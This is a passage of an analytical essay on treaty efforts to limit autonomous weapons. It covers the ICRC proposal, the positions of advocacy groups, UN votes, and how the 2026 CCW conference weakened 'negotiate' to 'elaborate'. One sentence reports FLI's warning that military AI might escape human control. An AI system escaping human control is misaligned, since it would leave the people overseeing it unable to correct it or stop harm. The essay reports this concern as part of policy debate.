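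Checking that armies obey such limits would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but an operator can change a weapon's search area by typing in a new number. A treaty could require each weapon to record its settings and what it attacked, though investigators would still have to persuade an army to hand over the records.

### Where the groups differ

The table compares what each group has asked for. It gives dates only for older demands, and a group may have a view even where its entry is blank.

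| | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots | FLI | Critical scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Prohibit | Prohibit (2013) | Prohibit | Prohibit (Suchman) |
| Unpredictable weapons | Prohibit | Prohibit (2013) | Prohibit offensive ones (2015) | Suspend (AI Now) |
| Weapons that attack objects | Restrict | Prohibit (2013) | Prohibit offensive ones (2015) | Suspend (AI Now) |
| Decision support | | | | Suspend (AI Now) or regulate (Jessica Dorsey) |
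| Forum | New CCW protocol | CCW | CCW, then elsewhere after November 2026 | Doubts about the CCW (Elke Schwarz) |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Binding | Ban (academics' 2018 letter) |

The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, may no longer differ much from the ICRC on weapons that attack objects. Human Rights Watch, one of its founders, called in 2025 for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and would regulate other autonomous systems.

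The largest difference is over decision support. The weapons described in the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) act "without human intervention", so an army could obey the whole two-part proposal and still use a system like Lavender. There is a practical case for leaving such systems out, because decision support includes maps, translation software and weather forecasts, and a treaty that tried to cover them all might never be finished. But a treaty could cover a smaller group, such as software that nominates people as targets, and require armies to record how long officers spend on each nomination and how many they reject.

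### Suchman's "Il/legal War"

The two-part proposal concerns how armies fight once a war has begun. In "Il/legal War", a chapter in Bareis and Bächle's 2025 book, Suchman extends the idea of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic control over going to war. Lawyers usually treat the two separately. The law of war applies equally to both sides, whoever started the fighting, while the UN Charter and national constitutions determine whether a government may go to war. An operator may therefore fully understand a strike and be able to stop it even if the public had no say in the war.

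The 2011 American air campaign in Libya shows how the choice of weapons can affect Congress's say over war. American law generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. When the campaign passed that limit, the Obama administration argued that it did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces were in little danger. By that reasoning, a president who fought with machines instead of troops might never need Congress's approval.

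A treaty based on Suchman's idea could require governments to treat an attack by an autonomous weapon as a use of armed force under their own laws, even if none of their soldiers were at risk. It could also require them to tell their parliaments when and where they had used such weapons, and to publish what is known about the dead. The treaty could impose the same duties for decision-support systems.

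Few states would let a weapons treaty change their rules for going to war, and many CCW members have no parliament that could block a war. Parliaments also approve bad wars, as Congress did when it authorised the invasion of Iraq. A duty to report the use of autonomous weapons is more realistic, and journalists and courts could use the information even where the parliamentary vote was a formality. It would also address the concerns of safety researchers who worry about coups, since a ruler who no longer needs soldiers' consent would find it harder to hide how he was using the weapons.

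### The General Assembly and the draft text

Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly and none has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to adopt resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to adopt resolution 79/62, which set up consultations in New York. The United States voted for both resolutions and Russia voted against both. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. This time the United States voted against, along with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

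These majorities overstate the support for a treaty, because a government could vote for a report or a consultation without agreeing to give up any weapon. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument, still about two-thirds of the UN's members.

An expert group in Geneva was drafting elements of a possible agreement. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft required "context appropriate human judgment and control". That phrase is easier for governments to accept than "meaningful human control" because each can decide what is appropriate in its own case. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, reported early that year that some participants had complained about the loss of earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. Without the wording on predictability, it would be harder to turn the draft into a ban on unpredictable weapons.

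UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, said in March that this would realistically not happen and that the group was struggling to agree even on non-binding elements.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC still saw value in the draft, writing that it captured much of the substance of the discussions. The ICRC urged the group to adopt the full set of elements, with some additions, as a basis for negotiating a binding treaty in 2027, the ICRC's preferred next step. In September the group adopted a report, which the United States and Russia had weakened considerably, according to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold is well informed but not neutral, since he works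 for Lex International, which wants a treaty. More than 70 states declared at the same session that they were ready to start negotiating.

On 23 September, supporters of a treaty held a forum in New York during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. The governments of Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines sponsored it with the UN Human Rights Office, the ICRC, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and The Elders, a group of former leaders. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) does not list Stop Killer Robots as a sponsor, although it was making the same demand. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the audience that the expert group's report was "not the ceiling, it is the floor".

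FLI's account of the forum mentions accidental strikes on schools and the automated killing of civilians, as well as terrorism, escalation and the danger that military AI will escape human control. FLI had left accidental targeting out of its 2015 letter, but by 2026 it was presenting the humanitarian case alongside its own. It didn't have to change its demand, because the two-part proposal already addressed both sets of concerns.

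### American and Russian objections

The American government explained its opposition in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards summarises. The government argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that nobody had shown them to be inherently indiscriminate. It repeated its 2018 claim that automation can reduce harm to civilians. It added that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, without creating one set of rules for countries that ratified the treaty and another for everyone else. The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding text.

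The complaint about two sets of rules applies to every treaty, including several that the United States has joined. The point about speed is stronger, because governments can take years to amend a treaty. They could partly address this by putting the general limits in the treaty and the technical details in an annex that is easier to revise.

The two sides agree more about existing law than they seem to. The ICRC told the Secretary-General in 2024 that the law of war already restricts autonomous weapons and prohibits inherently indiscriminate ones, but leaves some questions open. For example, the law requires a commander to take precautions against harming civilians, but it does not specify how long a drone may keep searching after someone last checked the area, which can affect the number of mistakes as much as the software does.

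The two-part proposal would still allow a ship to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, so the American claim about protecting civilians does not count against all of it. But the ICRC's rule against using autonomous weapons where civilians are present, read literally, would stop a city from defending itself the same way, and the United States could fairly ask for an exception. It has a weaker case against a ban on weapons that target people, because even if autonomy could spare some civilians, those weapons might not.

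Russia objected mainly to procedure and wording. Drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia refused to accept the agenda on the first day of the conference and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates then met informally to get round its veto. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind.

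Like Russia, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico. France wanted a partly binding "hybrid document", and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Under a consensus rule, a reluctant government can let another block an agreement, so it is hard to know how many would have objected if Russia had given way.

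### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened on 16 November. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 members, so if all 98 states were among them, more than three-quarters of the members were open to a binding protocol. Reuters gave a similar figure of about 100 states.

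A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week, and about a dozen states backed a more ambitious one-year deadline. The wording then changed, according to Løvold.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
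| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The expert group will report back in 2028, and any member can still prevent the result from becoming a binding protocol.

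Treaty supporters made most of the concessions. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours. Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer said that having no deal would be terrible for the world and for the UN (Reuters, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, The Straits Times, 2026). The expert group's mandate was due to expire in 2026, so without a decision the supporters could have lost the group as well as the treaty. Russia and the United States had less to fear from failure because neither wanted binding rules.

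The word "elaborate" leaves room for a treaty. In 2019, at Russia's suggestion, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding one. The absence of the word "protocol" matters more, but a treaty is still possible without it. In 2002 CCW members agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded bombs and shells left behind by wars, and it became a binding protocol the following year.

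However, that protocol mostly concerned clearing up after a war and did not deprive large armies of a weapon they relied on. Cluster munitions are a closer comparison. Several military powers wanted to keep them, and in 2011, after years of talks, the CCW's member states failed to agree on a protocol. Small drones are probably even harder to limit, since Russia is using them in a major war and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference.

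### Whether to leave the CCW

In the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published the day the conference ended, Max Tegmark called the deal an "empty agreement" and urged frustrated governments to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". At the start of that week, Anna Hehir, who leads FLI's work on military AI, had called for action "both within and beyond" the CCW.

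Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, focused on delay, which she said put civilians and humanity at risk. She also spoke of "AI in the targeting cycle", a phrase that covers decision support. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome and renewed its call for binding rules. Elke Schwarz's view was closer to FLI's, and she said the result called into question "the viability of the current negotiating framework".

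Hehir blamed governments for acting "in the interests of tech bosses and arms profiteers". That criticism sounds more like Schwarz's work on venture capital than FLI's 2015 letter, which named no company or army. Those interests may explain part of the American position, since the Pentagon's new suppliers want to sell it autonomous weapons, but they explain Russia's position poorly, because the Russian state owns most of its arms industry and wants the drones for its own war.

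Tegmark's statement also said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". Small drones are killing civilians, but most of those known to have done so had human pilots. The ICRC's claim that autonomous weapons are already in use is easier to support, since the term covers older weapons such as drones that search for radar signals and dive on the source. FLI risks weakening its case by using a fictional weapon's name for piloted drones, since officials could answer that the real ones already have a human in control.

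Governments that want a treaty now have several ways to pursue one.

| Route | Who can start it | Can Russia or the United States block it? |
|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | Already agreed, until 2028 | Yes |
| Special CCW conference | 65 members | They cannot stop it from meeting, but may be able to block a protocol |
| General Assembly | A majority vote | No |
| Independent conference | Any willing governments | No |

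In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed to the option of a special conference. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any member can propose a new protocol, and the Secretary-General must then ask the others for their views. If at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference follows, and countries outside the CCW can attend. The 98 states in the campaign's count would be more than enough. But the conference must adopt a new protocol in the same way as states adopted the CCW itself, which they did by consensus in 1980, so Russia would probably argue that it still had a veto.

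Governments can get around a consensus requirement by taking a treaty to the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Within a week, its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Governments can also negotiate outside the UN. Canada hosted the signing of the landmine treaty in 1997, and Norway led the talks that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008, three years before CCW negotiations on those weapons ended without agreement.

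Neither Russia nor the United States joined either of those bans. Critical scholars and humanitarian groups can still see value in a treaty without them, because it would bind many other armies, give courts a standard and make the weapons harder to justify publicly. Such a treaty would do much less for anyone who mainly fears nuclear escalation, since the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals would be free to automate their forces. Modest agreements among the great powers, such as the confidence-building measures that Christian Ruhl recommended, may do more to reduce that risk than a strong treaty among everyone else.

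Cheap mass killing falls somewhere between the two. China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, so a treaty without China would leave the largest source uncontrolled, even if every European factory checked its large orders as Stuart Russell proposed.

Even a treaty with many members may not last if its rules put them at a military disadvantage. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. All five border Russia, and they concluded that they needed a weapon it was using. A ban on autonomous weapons would put its members in the same position if Russia built pilotless weapons that hunted soldiers and the only effective reply was to build them too. Governments could reduce that pressure by investing in nets, jamming and other defences, which no version of the two-part proposal would prohibit.
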